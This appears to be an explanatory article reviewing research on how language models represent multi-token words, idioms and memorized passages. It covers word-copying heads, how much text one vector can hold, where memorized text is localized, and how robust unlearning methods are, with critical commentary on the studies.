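In the final layer of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, frequency and predictability both lowered the classifier's score, as expected. An increase of one standard deviation in frequency lowered it by 1.00, and the same increase in predictability lowered it by 2.72. In three small models trained on 150 million tokens, frequency lowered the score by 0.42 to 0.74 and predictability by only 0.14 to 0.23.

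These effects are small compared with the classifier's confidence. For OLMo, the average score was 8.25 on a log-odds scale, or a probability of 99.97%. Lowering the score by 2.72 reduces the probability only to 99.6%. The state at "up" in a predictable phrase has therefore shifted away from the ordinary word but remains easy to recognize, unlike the last tokens in the erasure study.

Another explanation is that "up" means something different in common phrases, as in "pick up the phone", which has little to do with direction. Houghton and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier that also had to recognize "up" inside words such as "cup" and "puppy". The frequency effect persisted in all four models. The predictability effect persisted in OLMo and one of the small models, disappeared in another and reversed in the largest. They also tested Whisper, a speech recognition model. The part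 that writes the transcript showed both effects, but the results for the part that processes the sound were unclear.

The study is good evidence that frequency affects how a model represents "up", though only for one English construction. It is weaker evidence that the model stores whole phrases. Houghton and colleagues argue that "up" would look the same everywhere if models built phrases from their parts, but attention changes a token's states in any context. They also tested only how recognizable "up" is, and not whether the state at "up" identifies the whole phrase, which Kaplan and colleagues did test for split words.

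Idioms are a clearer case because their meaning doesn't follow from their words. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) concludes from interventions that early layers, especially their feed-forward networks, combine an idiom's words into a single representation of its figurative meaning, much as they combine the pieces of a word split into several tokens. The literal meaning is also kept, and takes a separate, more direct route to the output. Gomes found attention heads in Gemma 2-2B that respond to many different idioms, and also found that early processing increases attention between an idiom's tokens in later layers.

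### Copying a word and writing it out

If a model has a unit for a word, it should be able to use the unit as a whole. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found attention heads that do this when a model repeats something from earlier in its prompt. Researchers already knew of heads that copy the next token. The team looked for heads that copy entire words by testing which ones raise the probability of the token after next. Their prompts repeated a series of random tokens, which was followed the first time by a name or word such as "waxwing" ("w", "ax", "wing"). Some heads at the position before the second "w" made "ax" more likely once "w" was in place. The strongest such effect was at least three times smaller when random tokens replaced the word, so these heads mainly copy meaningful units.

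When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane" (split into "window", "p" and "ane"), the heads that copy tokens attend to "window", the next token to be produced. The heads that copy words attend to "ane", the last token, where the model has assembled the whole word. This is evidence that the model uses the assembled word at the last token.

The researchers then disabled each kind of head. Without the word-copying heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at translating words and finding synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token-copying heads, it could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate and copy lists of English words. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, while the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

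With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase long sentences it was supposed to copy. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines", left out a phrase and reordered others. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short loop in a program as a single line that does the same thing. The models kept the meaning but not the exact wording. In another experiment, researchers took the outputs of Llama-2-7B's word-copying heads as it translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". The word-copying heads carry something closer to a concept than to a sequence of tokens.

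To write a phrase out, the model has to turn the concept back into tokens in the right order. If it has learned the spelling, its weights can supply those tokens. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) describes a learned vector that prompts a model to write an entity's full name from a single hidden state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses single-token scores to find promising first tokens, then has the model complete them. In both cases, the hidden state indicates which name or concept to write, and the model supplies at least some of the wording.

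A model may therefore have a unit for a phrase even if it fails to write the phrase. Llama-2-7B may have had units for some of the 22.6% of split words it never repeated, but been unable to recover their spelling from those units. A model that has read "a piece of cake" may also represent it as a unit meaning "easy". It could then write "very simple", which would paraphrase the idiom well without recalling its wording.

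## How much text can one vector hold?

A researcher who fails to recover a phrase from a hidden state might suspect that the vector is too small to hold it. Simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on how much a vector can hold. To find out how much of that capacity a model can use, researchers have searched for vectors that make the model write out a chosen text.

### The limit in bits

If a vector consists of d numbers and a computer stores each in b bits, the vector can carry at most d × b bits of information. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes at most log₂ V bits. The vector therefore has room for any sequence of up to

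L = (d × b) / log₂ V

tokens. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* works this out for 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the sizes in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B:

- vector: 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits
- one token: log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits
- sequence: 32,768 / 16.97 ≈ 1,931 tokens

GPT-J's hidden states have twice as many numbers, and its vocabulary is smaller. At 16 bits per number, the formula gives about 4,195 tokens.

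L is an upper limit only for arbitrary sequences, although the paper describes it as the most tokens a model can generate from one vector. There are more sequences of 1,932 tokens than there are vectors of 32,768 bits, so some of these sequences have no vector that generates them. A model that has memorized a 5,000-token licence could still generate all of it from a vector that only identifies the licence. The formula also counts every bit of every number in the vector, but the model is unlikely to respond to all of them.

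### Searching for a vector

To measure how much of this room a model can use, the researchers placed a random vector at the start of the input, followed by a chosen text. They froze the model's weights and adjusted only the vector, for up to 5,000 steps, to raise the probability of each token given the vector and the tokens before it. They ran a separate search for each text, which took 10 to 20 minutes for larger models and longer texts. They used 50 passages at each length and required more than 99% of the tokens to be correct under teacher forcing.

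A model can predict many tokens of ordinary English without any help, so the token count overstates what the vector contributes. The researchers therefore also measured the information gain:

gain = H(text) − H(text given the vector)

Here H is the text's total cross-entropy, the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 without the vector and nearly 1 with it, the vector has contributed about 3 bits.

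| Model | Numbers in the vector | Longest book passage (tokens) | Gain on books (bits) | Longest random text (tokens) | Gain on random text (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 793 | 139 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 2,120 | 316 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 792 | 4,541 |

The random texts consisted of words drawn from a list of 100,000. In Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could hold only half as many tokens of random text as of ordinary text, but the gain in bits was nearly the same because random words are harder to predict. So the limit is better expressed in bits than in tokens. When a text was too long to reproduce, the vector still lowered its total cross-entropy by about the same amount.

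Some of the books may have been in the models' training data, but fan fiction published after October 2024, too late to be included for any of the models, gave the same maximum of 1,568 tokens and a gain of 4,769 bits. The method therefore doesn't depend on the model having memorized the text.

In practice, the model limits how much text one vector can hold long before the vector's number of bits does. Even the gain of 4,866 bits is only about 7% of the 65,536 bits in Llama-3.1-8B's input vector. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have vectors of the same size, yet the gain on books was almost three times as large for Llama-3.2-1B.

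Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 of them. The learned prompt in *Future Lens* consists of ten trained vectors. In Pythia-2.8B, one vector held 128 tokens, so ten might hold more than 1,000. The learned prompt therefore has room to store common phrases of its own, which affects how to read its results.

### From 99% to exact reproduction

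*Progressive Cramming* repeated the experiment with 1,568-token texts in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy was 99.96% under teacher forcing, or an average of about 0.6 wrong tokens per text. It was 40.44% under greedy decoding, where one early mistake can make the later tokens wrong too.

The standard deviation under greedy decoding was 48.63 percentage points, close to the maximum possible for that average, so the model must have reproduced some texts almost completely and others hardly at all. Errors tend to come at the start of a text. In another set of runs, teacher-forced accuracy was 99.1%, but the model got the first two tokens of every text wrong, and greedy accuracy was 0.4%.

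The researchers then changed the search to optimize the vector until the model produced the first token of the text, then add the second token and continue from the vector they already had. They repeated this for each token until they could no longer reach perfect accuracy within a fixed number of steps. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gave an average of 1,438 tokens (standard deviation 380) and a gain of about 4,391 bits. The stricter test lowers the original estimate only moderately.

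In the paper's main results, these vectors reach 100% accuracy under greedy decoding too, but its appendix reports that ordinary greedy decoding recovers only about 68% of the text in Llama-3.1-8B. The search stops as soon as the correct token has the highest score, even if the next one is almost equal. Ordinary generation processes the text in pieces of growing length, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences are tiny but can reverse a near-tie.

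Generating text with the same computation as in the search restores most of the lost tokens. Requiring the correct token to lead by a clear margin also makes the vectors more robust. With a margin of 1 and extra weight on tokens that fell short of it, ordinary greedy decoding made no errors, but the average length dropped to 700 tokens. One vector in this model therefore holds 1,438 tokens or 700, depending on how reliably the text has to be reproduced.

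These figures also depend on the search. When the researchers restricted the vector to a space of 256 dimensions, which makes the search easier, Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,697 tokens with the original stopping rule. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no suitable vector exists.

In Llama-3.1-8B, tokens that the model found less probable in context tended to take more steps to add (rank correlation 0.59). In SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller open model, the researchers let the model read up to 1,024 tokens of preceding text, which the vector did not have to encode. This hardly changed how much new text the vector could hold (about 360 tokens, compared with 335 without it).

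### Stored meaning or steering?

A vector that makes a model write a passage might represent what the passage means, in a form the model can use for other purposes, or it might only push the model into producing the right tokens. *Progressive Cramming* tested this on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a short text. It found such a vector for each text and placed it in front of the original. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, even though the whole text was still in its input.

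The researchers also removed the original text and left SmolLM2-1.7B with only the vector. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, dropped from 68.7% to 30.9%, where guessing would give 25%. They included only cases in which the model reproduced the text perfectly from the vector. The model could therefore recite a question but could hardly use the vector to choose an answer.

Llama-3.1-8B had to write its answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 63.2% to zero when one vector encoded both the worked examples and the question, and none of its outputs contained a readable answer. A random vector left accuracy at 62.7%, so an unfamiliar input is not enough to cause the failure. But the model may have failed only because it started reciting the prompt, which the vector was trained to make it do. The multiple-choice results are better evidence about meaning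 because the model doesn't have to write anything.

Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, ran into the same problem while looking for reversible sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a vector that represents a piece of text, for example in a search engine, and the exact wording usually can't be recovered from it. Using a similar search, they found vectors from which Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 test passages, in English and Spanish. The two sets of longer passages averaged 213 and 237 tokens. On the 213-token set, Llama 3.2 3B reproduced only 7 of 20 passages and GPT-2 reproduced none. They could not get the models to use the vectors for anything except reproducing the text, but they suspect that further training would make other uses possible.

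*Progressive Cramming* investigates where the vector interferes with other tasks by preventing later positions from attending to it in some layers. Blocking attention in only the first several layers brought HellaSwag accuracy back to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. When the blocking started at the last layer and extended backwards, HellaSwag accuracy stayed low until the early layers were blocked too. Some late layers directed a large share of their attention to the vector, yet blocking any one of them made little difference.

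The same interactions therefore make the model reproduce the passage and disrupt its normal processing of text. Their location in the early layers is not by itself evidence against stored meaning, since models also assemble ordinary words there. But an ordinary word doesn't make the model worse at processing the text that follows.

How much text a vector can hold also depends on the network that reads it. The researchers cut models down to their first few layers, trained them briefly again, and repeated the search. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 97 tokens with one layer, 184 with two, 400 with four and 1,438 with all 32. In a comparison of three SmolLM2 models of different widths, each cut to eight layers, the average was 42 tokens with vectors of 576 numbers and 429 with vectors of 2,048.

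They conclude that capacity rises steadily with depth and width, but in their own results SmolLM2-1.7B held 455 tokens with its first eight layers and only 335 with all 24. Only the shortened model had received extra training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

The strongest evidence for steering may be a test in which the researchers replaced the weights in all of SmolLM2-1.7B's layers with random ones, keeping only the input table and the output matrix. They could still find vectors that reproduced 148 tokens on average, even though random layers can't contain a learned way of representing what a passage means. With random weights in the output matrix, the vectors reproduced only 33 tokens.

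Different searches for the same text also produce very different vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, searches that started from the same vector but used different step sizes produced vectors that were typically about 1.5 times as far from each other as from the starting point, although their information gain was almost the same. A linear probe depends on information having a consistent direction, so it would presumably fail to read the text from such vectors.

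### Many tokens in a single pass

In the cramming experiments, the model can draw on the earlier tokens of the text as well as the vector. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, removed this help. For a text of N tokens, they gave a frozen model one vector e, followed by N − 1 copies of another vector m:

e, m, m, …, m

The model processes this input once and has to output each token of the text at that token's position. To produce "New York City" this way, it would have to predict "City" without "New York" in the input.

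With both vectors optimized for each text, Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of ordinary text or 512 tokens of random words with at least 99% accuracy. When texts shared m, so that everything specific to a text had to come from e, the maximum fell to 362 tokens of ordinary text and 256 of random words. These figures may be too low, because the search often had not finished after 5,000 steps and was sensitive to its starting point. In a separate test, 256 texts of 256 tokens each shared one m, and the best of ten searches for each text gave almost perfect accuracy.

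Copies of a single vector work poorly, even for very short texts. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was 45% for texts of two tokens and 17% for texts of four. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that the model may need a separate vector to absorb attention that isn't useful elsewhere. Llama's attention mechanism offers a simpler explanation. A token's position affects only its attention weight, and a weighted average of identical inputs is the same whatever the weights are. The hidden states at all positions are therefore identical, so the model has to predict the same token everywhere. With e at the start, the mixture of e and m can vary by position.

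Measured by information, one-pass generation most often reached about half the capacity of token-by-token generation on ordinary text. The tokens already written therefore help substantially in cramming, as they do in *Future Lens* when the reader gets "New" before it predicts "York". But a model can still produce hundreds of tokens in one pass, without that help.

The vectors may also contain more than instructions for producing tokens. Mezentsev and Oseledets had a model write several continuations of the same passage and found a vector for each. These vectors were closer together than vectors for equally similar texts that continued different passages. They seem to reflect something about the original passage, even though it wasn't used to find them. This is evidence against the view that the vectors only steer the model's output, at least for one-pass generation, but it is unclear whether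 a model could use the extra information.

### A ten-digit number

A comparison with a phone number shows how large these capacities are. The following figures are arithmetic, not measurements. A random ten-digit number has 10¹⁰ possible values, so specifying it takes log₂ 10¹⁰ ≈ 33 bits. That is:

- 0.1% of the 32,768 bits in a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers
- 0.8% of the 4,391 bits that progressive cramming gained in Llama-3.1-8B

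At this rate, one vector could hold about 130 such numbers. If the first three digits were known, the rest would take only 23 bits. The vector would need to hold even fewer bits if the model had stored the number in its weights, since picking one of a million stored numbers takes about 20 bits.

Digits are harder to predict than ordinary prose, but the results on random words suggest that a vector can hold unpredictable text if it takes few enough bits in total. The Spanish collection that Sastre and Rosá used includes YouTube links, which are more like phone numbers than random words are. A video's code is 11 arbitrary characters, or about 66 bits, twice as many as a ten-digit number. They don't specify whether any of the 20 passages they tested contained a link. In any case, the size of a hidden state would not prevent it from holding a phone number.

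### Why ordinary hidden states may hold much less

The search for a crammed vector starts from the finished text and adjusts the vector hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a model computes an ordinary hidden state in one pass, without access to the text that will follow. That a suitable vector exists is therefore weak evidence that a model ever produces one.

Even networks trained to compress text in a single pass do much worse than the search. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* puts the limit for existing lossless methods at about ten tokens per vector. Sastre and Rosá compare their results with those of 500xCompressor, which uses a trained encoder and scored around 0.6 on word overlap, where a perfect copy scores 1, when compressing passages of about 200 tokens into one token. An ordinary model isn't trained for this task, so it is unlikely to do better.

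The vectors are also sensitive to small changes. *Progressive Cramming* measured the area, within a plane through the search path, where a vector could be moved while keeping accuracy above 90%. In all four models tested, this area shrank by a factor of about 100 during the search. Hidden states vary with the wording of the prompt, so even if one prompt happened to produce a suitable vector for a long passage, a slightly different prompt probably would not.

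A crammed vector also enters before the first layer, so the whole network can help turn it into text. A hidden state halfway through GPT-J has only 14 layers left, and the experiments with shortened models suggest that the model could recover less text from it as a result. An ordinary state also has to help the model continue the text it was given. If the state at "in" worked like a crammed vector, it might yield "New York City" but leave the model worse at processing the rest of the sentence.

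The capacity results are more useful for interpreting failures. The best reader in *Future Lens* recovered the second upcoming token less than half the time, although the vectors could in principle hold thousands of tokens. Lack of room can't be the reason, so either GPT-J had not encoded the token in that state or the reader could not extract it.

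## Is a memorized passage recalled from one state or from many?

Even if one hidden state can hold a memorized passage, a model may not recall the passage from a single state. Researchers have looked for memorized passages both in the weights, which stay the same for every prompt, and in the hidden states, which the model computes anew each time. A few weights might be essential for recall even if no single state encodes the passage, so the two searches can have different results. If a passage depended on a few weights, a developer could delete it by changing only those weights.

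### The case for a definite place

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. From 13,450 passages of the Pile, they picked 442 whose last 50 tokens the model reproduced exactly when given the first 50. They compared these with 12,422 passages on which the model made a mistake within the first 11 tokens it generated.

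The first experiment replaced prompt tokens one at a time with random ones. In a newsletter sign-up text, changing the word "email" about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt shortened the correct continuation from 50 tokens to 5. Most other tokens mattered much less. On average, a replacement made a memorized continuation lose 12 tokens, compared with 33 for an unmemorized one. Recall of these passages is therefore robust to most changes but can depend heavily on a few distinctive words.

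Next, they computed gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on the continuation. The gradients were smaller overall for memorized passages, but the first six layers accounted for 59% of their total, compared with 29% for unmemorized ones. To find the weights that matter specifically for memorized text, the researchers used an objective with two parts:

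−L(memorized passage) + KL(original predictions ; new predictions)

Here L is the model's error, and the KL term penalizes changes in its predictions on unmemorized passages. Minimizing the sum makes the model forget the passage without otherwise changing. The gradients of this objective were largest in attention head 2 of layer 1 (counting from 0), in the matrix that determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

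This head attends to rare words. Across 1,000 passages, the correlation between a token's frequency and the head's attention to it was −0.97. In the newsletter text it attends to "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attend to punctuation and common words. Stoehr and colleagues hypothesize that the model computes a signature of each passage from its rare words and uses it to look the passage up. If so, one state might well identify the whole passage.

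They also tested whether changing only the weights they had found could remove a passage. Ten training steps on the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients cut the correct continuation of memorized passages from 50 tokens to an average of 26.75. Unmemorized passages kept an average of 45.84 of the 50 tokens the model had originally written. Training all the weights did no better (26.90 and 45.11), and training a random 0.1% had almost no effect on the memorized passages. Chang, Thomason and Jia similarly tried to remove passages by pruning the individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward networks, that seem most responsible for them.

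In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues found an even more concentrated effect in Pythia models. They estimated how much each weight had contributed to learning 64 memorized sequences. In Pythia-1B, setting the 1 in 50,000 weights with the highest estimates to zero (not counting the input embeddings) ended verbatim recall of the sequences and hardly affected the error on other text. Switching off a single attention head in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 sequences extractable, but it also raised the error on other text by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity.

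These results show that small parts of a model can be essential for recall, but those parts need not store the passage. A head that picks out rare words may only supply information that the model needs to find the passage elsewhere. Eichin and colleagues also selected their weights using the same 64 sequences they tested them on, so it is unclear whether removing those weights would affect other memorized text. In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, they found no single head with a comparable effect, although they searched only three layers. They suggest that larger models have several copies of the mechanism.

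Stoehr and colleagues report that many layers and components take part in memorization, and they don't claim that their head alone explains it. Their activation patching pointed to different components than the gradients did, and they did not test the head by switching it off. The 0.1% of weights they trained could be anywhere in the model.

### Planting new text in a model

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts suspect that models reconstruct memorized passages largely with the features they use for all text. If so, there would be no separate store of memorized passages.

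To test this, researchers planted new text in Pythia models by training two copies of a saved checkpoint further. The control copy received the next part of the original training data. The treatment copy received the same data, except that new sequences replaced part of it at regular intervals, such as once every 10,000 or 50,000 examples. Any difference between the two models must come from the planted text. This version of the strict test of memorization takes less compute. The planted sequences were 256 tokens long and came from texts published after the Pile's cutoff date. The researchers also made versions with the tokens in random order.

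Huang and colleagues first examined the claim that a model can memorize a passage after seeing it once. In a sample of sequences that Pythia-6.9B had memorized, 94% occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, or roughly 20 times in the whole corpus. The researchers went through the other 6% by hand:

- 54% followed a template, and the prompt usually supplied the variable parts.
- 21% were variants of other text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording.
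- 17% continued a pattern, such as a numbered list.
- 8% combined several common pieces in a way that the prompt specified.

One passage pairs the abbreviations of liver enzymes with their full names. It occurs once in the training data, but the full names are common, and an earlier checkpoint could already write it. Apparent memorization after one exposure therefore mostly reflects reconstruction or an undercount of similar text.

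They also tested single exposures directly by planting a text in one batch and training for another 200 steps. With batches of 128 sequences, Pythia-6.9B reproduced on average at most 12 tokens of an ordinary text and about 5 of a shuffled one. The number fell as the batches grew, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. The learning rate was about twice the original, which should have made memorization easier. They conclude that models up to about this size are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence from one exposure. This conclusion applies to long passages. Twelve tokens would be enough for many short phrases, although the model may have guessed some of the twelve from context.

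When the researchers repeated the planted text, later checkpoints memorized longer stretches than earlier ones. Pythia-2.8B also memorized more than the 160-million-parameter model, even though it saw each sequence half as often. Ordinary text was easier to memorize than shuffled text in all but one case. If recall depended only on a unique identifier, shuffled text should have been easier, because it is full of unusual token combinations. The result therefore counts against the simplest version of the rare-word signature. But shuffled text is also less predictable, so the model has more to store, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this extra storage from the benefit of a distinctive identifier.

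### Replacing the trigger's states

If a model recalled a passage from one state in the trigger, every token of the continuation should depend on that state. Huang and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They gave the model the trigger and any tokens of the passage it had already written, then replaced one of the trigger's hidden states with the state at the same layer and position from a run on random text. If the model still predicted the next token of the passage, that token didn't depend on the replaced state. They repeated this for every layer and position in the trigger.

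The Stanford AI Lab explains the result with the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, in which the Dursleys of Privet Drive are proud to be perfectly normal, "thank you very much". When the model is about to write "thank", replacing a single state in the trigger can change its prediction. The important states include one at "Dursley" in layer 9, which presumably encodes something about the character rather than the spelling of the name. When the model is about to write "much", replacing any single state in the trigger does not change the prediction, which depends on "thank" and "very", words the model has just written.

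The researchers summarize such results in a dependency score for each token. It should be 1 if there is a state in the trigger whose replacement always changes the prediction, and 0 if no replacement ever does. A second measure counts the states whose replacement changes the prediction more than 10% of the time. (The formulas in the paper don't match this description. Read literally, a single irrelevant state would bring a token's score down to 0, and the second measure would count states that don't matter.)

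Across 50 planted sequences in the 160-million-parameter model, the share of tokens that depended on the trigger fell over the continuation. Tokens that depended on it relied mostly on middle-layer states. The others often depended on nearby grammar, as when a closing bracket depends on the opening one. In sequences without a clear structure, more tokens depended on rare tokens in the trigger, which agrees with Stoehr and colleagues' findings. Fifty memorized passages in Pythia-6.9B gave similar results. Huang and colleagues conclude that no representation of the trigger causally encodes the entire sequence.

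They also found that the trigger doesn't need to contain any particular word. Pythia-6.9B still recited the rest of the sentence when they changed Privet Drive to Oak Street, and when they kept Privet Drive but replaced the Dursleys with the Weasleys, another family from the books, and slightly changed the wording. Other small changes, such as replacing "proud to say" with "glad to say", made the model write something else.

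These variations point to a weakness in the patching experiment. If either the family or the street is enough to identify the book, replacing the state for one of them may change nothing because the model can use the other. Replacing one state may also change nothing if attention has already copied the information to several positions. A token may therefore depend on the trigger as a whole even though replacing any single state doesn't affect it. Replacing many of the trigger's states at once would be a better test.

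For "much", the conclusion probably holds anyway, because "Thank you very" is enough to predict it in almost any text. The stronger claim, that no state encodes the whole passage, needs evidence from less predictable continuations. But in those cases, the tokens already written also help identify the passage. After 20 tokens of a novel, those tokens alone may be enough to identify it, and the model could look up the next token using a single state at its current position. The trigger would then become less important even though each step relied on one state. The results do show that the model doesn't have to keep returning to one state in the trigger.

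Lasy and colleagues found evidence that starting a passage takes more than continuing one, which fits this view. The trigger seems to matter most for the first tokens, after which the earlier tokens of the passage cue the later ones.

### Moving states into a model that never saw the passage

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues ran both 160-million-parameter models on the same trigger, copied hidden states from the treatment model into the control model at one layer, and let the control model continue. They analysed 2,000 tokens from 120 memorized sequences, but excluded about a quarter of these tokens because the control model could already predict them without the copied states.

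Copying the last layer's states into the control model made it write the next memorized token 85% of the time. This mainly confirms that the two models' states are compatible, since only the output step remains after the last layer. With states from the best layers, the control model could write one or two memorized tokens but almost never four.

The paper says that the researchers made these measurements "across all trigger tokens", which could mean they copied the states at every position at once or one position at a time. The 85% figure suggests they copied them all at once, because changing a last-layer state anywhere except at the final position can't affect the next token, so an average over single positions would be far lower. If so, the result is stronger than in the patching experiment, because even a full layer of the trigger's states was not enough to produce the passage.

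But the control model also lacked the weights that learned the passage, so it had to process the first memorized token with weights that contained nothing about what follows. A state that only identified the passage, like the pointer Bau describes, would be useless to it. The experiment is good evidence that the states don't encode the continuation in a form that any similar model could use, but it doesn't rule out that one of them identifies the passage for the model that memorized it.

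The researchers also asked whether the memorizing model uses new machinery or mostly its old machinery. For each attention or feed-forward component, they calculated

R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

where each p is how often the control model writes the next memorized token. For p_out, it receives the component's output from the treatment model. For p_in, it receives only the component's input and computes the output with its own weights. For p_none, the component gets neither. Suppose these rates were 50%, 34% and 10%. Then R would be 24/40, or 60%, so the control model's component would do 60% of what the treatment model's component does, without having learned the passage.

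R was above 50% for most components. It was only about 30% for the feed-forward networks in layers 1 and 3 and for attention in layers 1 and 4, so these probably hold more of the new information. Lower layers also stood out in GPT-Neo. But R covers only the next token, and producing one token from a prepared input is a small part of reciting a passage.

### Why *Future Lens* looks more favourable

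Pal and colleagues recovered much more from a single state. Their learned prompt recovered the second upcoming token 48% of the time, and sometimes a complete title. But they tested whether a trained prompt could recover upcoming tokens from a state when also given the correct earlier tokens, while Huang and colleagues' patching experiment tested whether the model depends on a state when it writes the passage normally.

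Both results can be true of the same state. It might contain enough information to produce "York" in another prompt, even though the model doesn't need it in the original one.

The transfer experiments also differ in whether the receiving model already knew the text. Pal and colleagues moved states within GPT-J, whose weights contain whatever it knows about a phrase, while the control model had never seen the planted passages. *Future Lens* also covers only four tokens, so a state that helps predict only the next one or two would count as a success there but fail a test of whole passages.

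Researchers could settle more of this with a combined experiment. They could insert the last state of a trigger from the treatment model into an unrelated prompt in the same model, then count how many tokens of the planted passage follow. Doing the same in the control model would show how much of the passage the state makes predictable without the model having memorized it. Because the researchers choose the planted text, they would also know that the model had not learned it from other documents.

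### What unlearning leaves behind

If a model stored a memorized passage in one place, removing what is stored there should make the model forget the passage for every prompt. Huang and colleagues tested this with three unlearning methods on GPT-Neo-125M, using 90 passages that the model could continue for 50 tokens. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the passage less likely. Sparse fine-tuning, from Stoehr and colleagues, changes only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Neuron pruning, following Chang and colleagues, removes 0.1% of the neurons.

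The researchers tried about 1,000 variations of each prompt after unlearning. Shifted prompts left out tokens at the beginning or added up to 20 more tokens of the passage at the end. Reworded prompts replaced one word, or one run of digits, with something similar. The table takes the best result for each passage and gives the average number of tokens that still matched the memorized text.

| Unlearning method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
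|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

The variations typically recovered 10 to 15 more tokens than the original prompt. For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages that the model could still reproduce in full rose from 22% to 56%. Neuron pruning was more robust to the variations, but the pruned model often wrote repetitive text when the prompt changed, so part of its apparent success came from damage to the model.

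The comparison makes recovery look somewhat easier than it is. The best of 1,000 attempts will nearly always beat a single attempt, and a prompt that includes 20 more tokens of the passage gives the model more context for predicting the rest. Some of the text is also formulaic and can be guessed without memorization. A control model not trained on the passages would show how much of the gain comes from guessing.

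Guessing can't explain every case. One passage contains a long hexadecimal code from blockchain data. After gradient ascent, the model completed the original prompt with a wrong code, although a run of about 20 digits was correct. When the researchers cut the prompt's first few characters, the model wrote all 56 remaining digits correctly. The unlearning had blocked one way of reaching the code without removing it. Sparse fine-tuning had the same weakness, so the weights that Stoehr and colleagues found may matter mainly for the prompts used to find them.

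### How training builds up a passage

Experiments on a finished model can't show how a passage came to be stored. Eichin and colleagues therefore followed memorized sequences through Pythia's training, using saved checkpoints and simulated training steps. They split the effect of each training example on the error for a sequence x into three factors:

change in error on x = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

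Here u is the change the example makes to the weights (written so that training subtracts it), and Φ is the gradient of the error on x. The first factor measures how sensitive the error on x is to changes in the weights, the second measures the size of the change, and the sign of the cosine shows whether the change lowers the error (positive) or raises it (negative).

Memorized sequences differed from others mainly in the cosine. When the example was the sequence itself, the average cosine in Pythia-1B was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized sequences with more than five copies in the training data, about 0.25 for rarer memorized sequences, and 0.18 for sequences the model did not memorize. Each exposure therefore taught the model more about a sequence it would end up memorizing than about one it would not.

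Other training data also affected memorization. For the frequently repeated sequences, the cosine with the rest of the data was negative for most of training, so the model kept partly forgetting them and needed more copies to compensate. Other data interfered little with the rarer memorized sequences, which could explain how a model memorizes some text from few copies. But the researchers counted only exact copies, and by the reasoning of Huang and colleagues, some of the rare sequences may also have had near-duplicates.

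After 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training, the model already had a lower error on both kinds of memorized sequences than on the comparison text. By step 10,000 it predicted more than 80% of their tokens correctly when given the earlier ones. For many of the sequences, it took much longer to recall 32 tokens in a row exactly. This suggests that a model learns a passage as many separate predictions that gradually become reliable, rather than as one entry that it stores whole. But these averages would also improve gradually if the model stored whole sequences all at once, each at a different time.

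Basic grammatical ability levelled off at around the same stage of training. This timing is consistent with memorization drawing on general language skills, but two abilities can develop together without sharing any mechanism.

### How many attention heads does recall need?

Attention can be necessary for recall without storing anything new. Huang and colleagues trained the 160-million-parameter model on planted text while keeping all its attention weights fixed. With one exposure every 10,000 examples, it memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% of what the fully trainable model memorized. It could not memorize the sequences when exposures fell to one every 50,000 examples. So with enough repetition, the feed-forward networks can learn a passage that existing attention heads then help to retrieve. The rare-word head in GPT-Neo could help retrieval in the same way.

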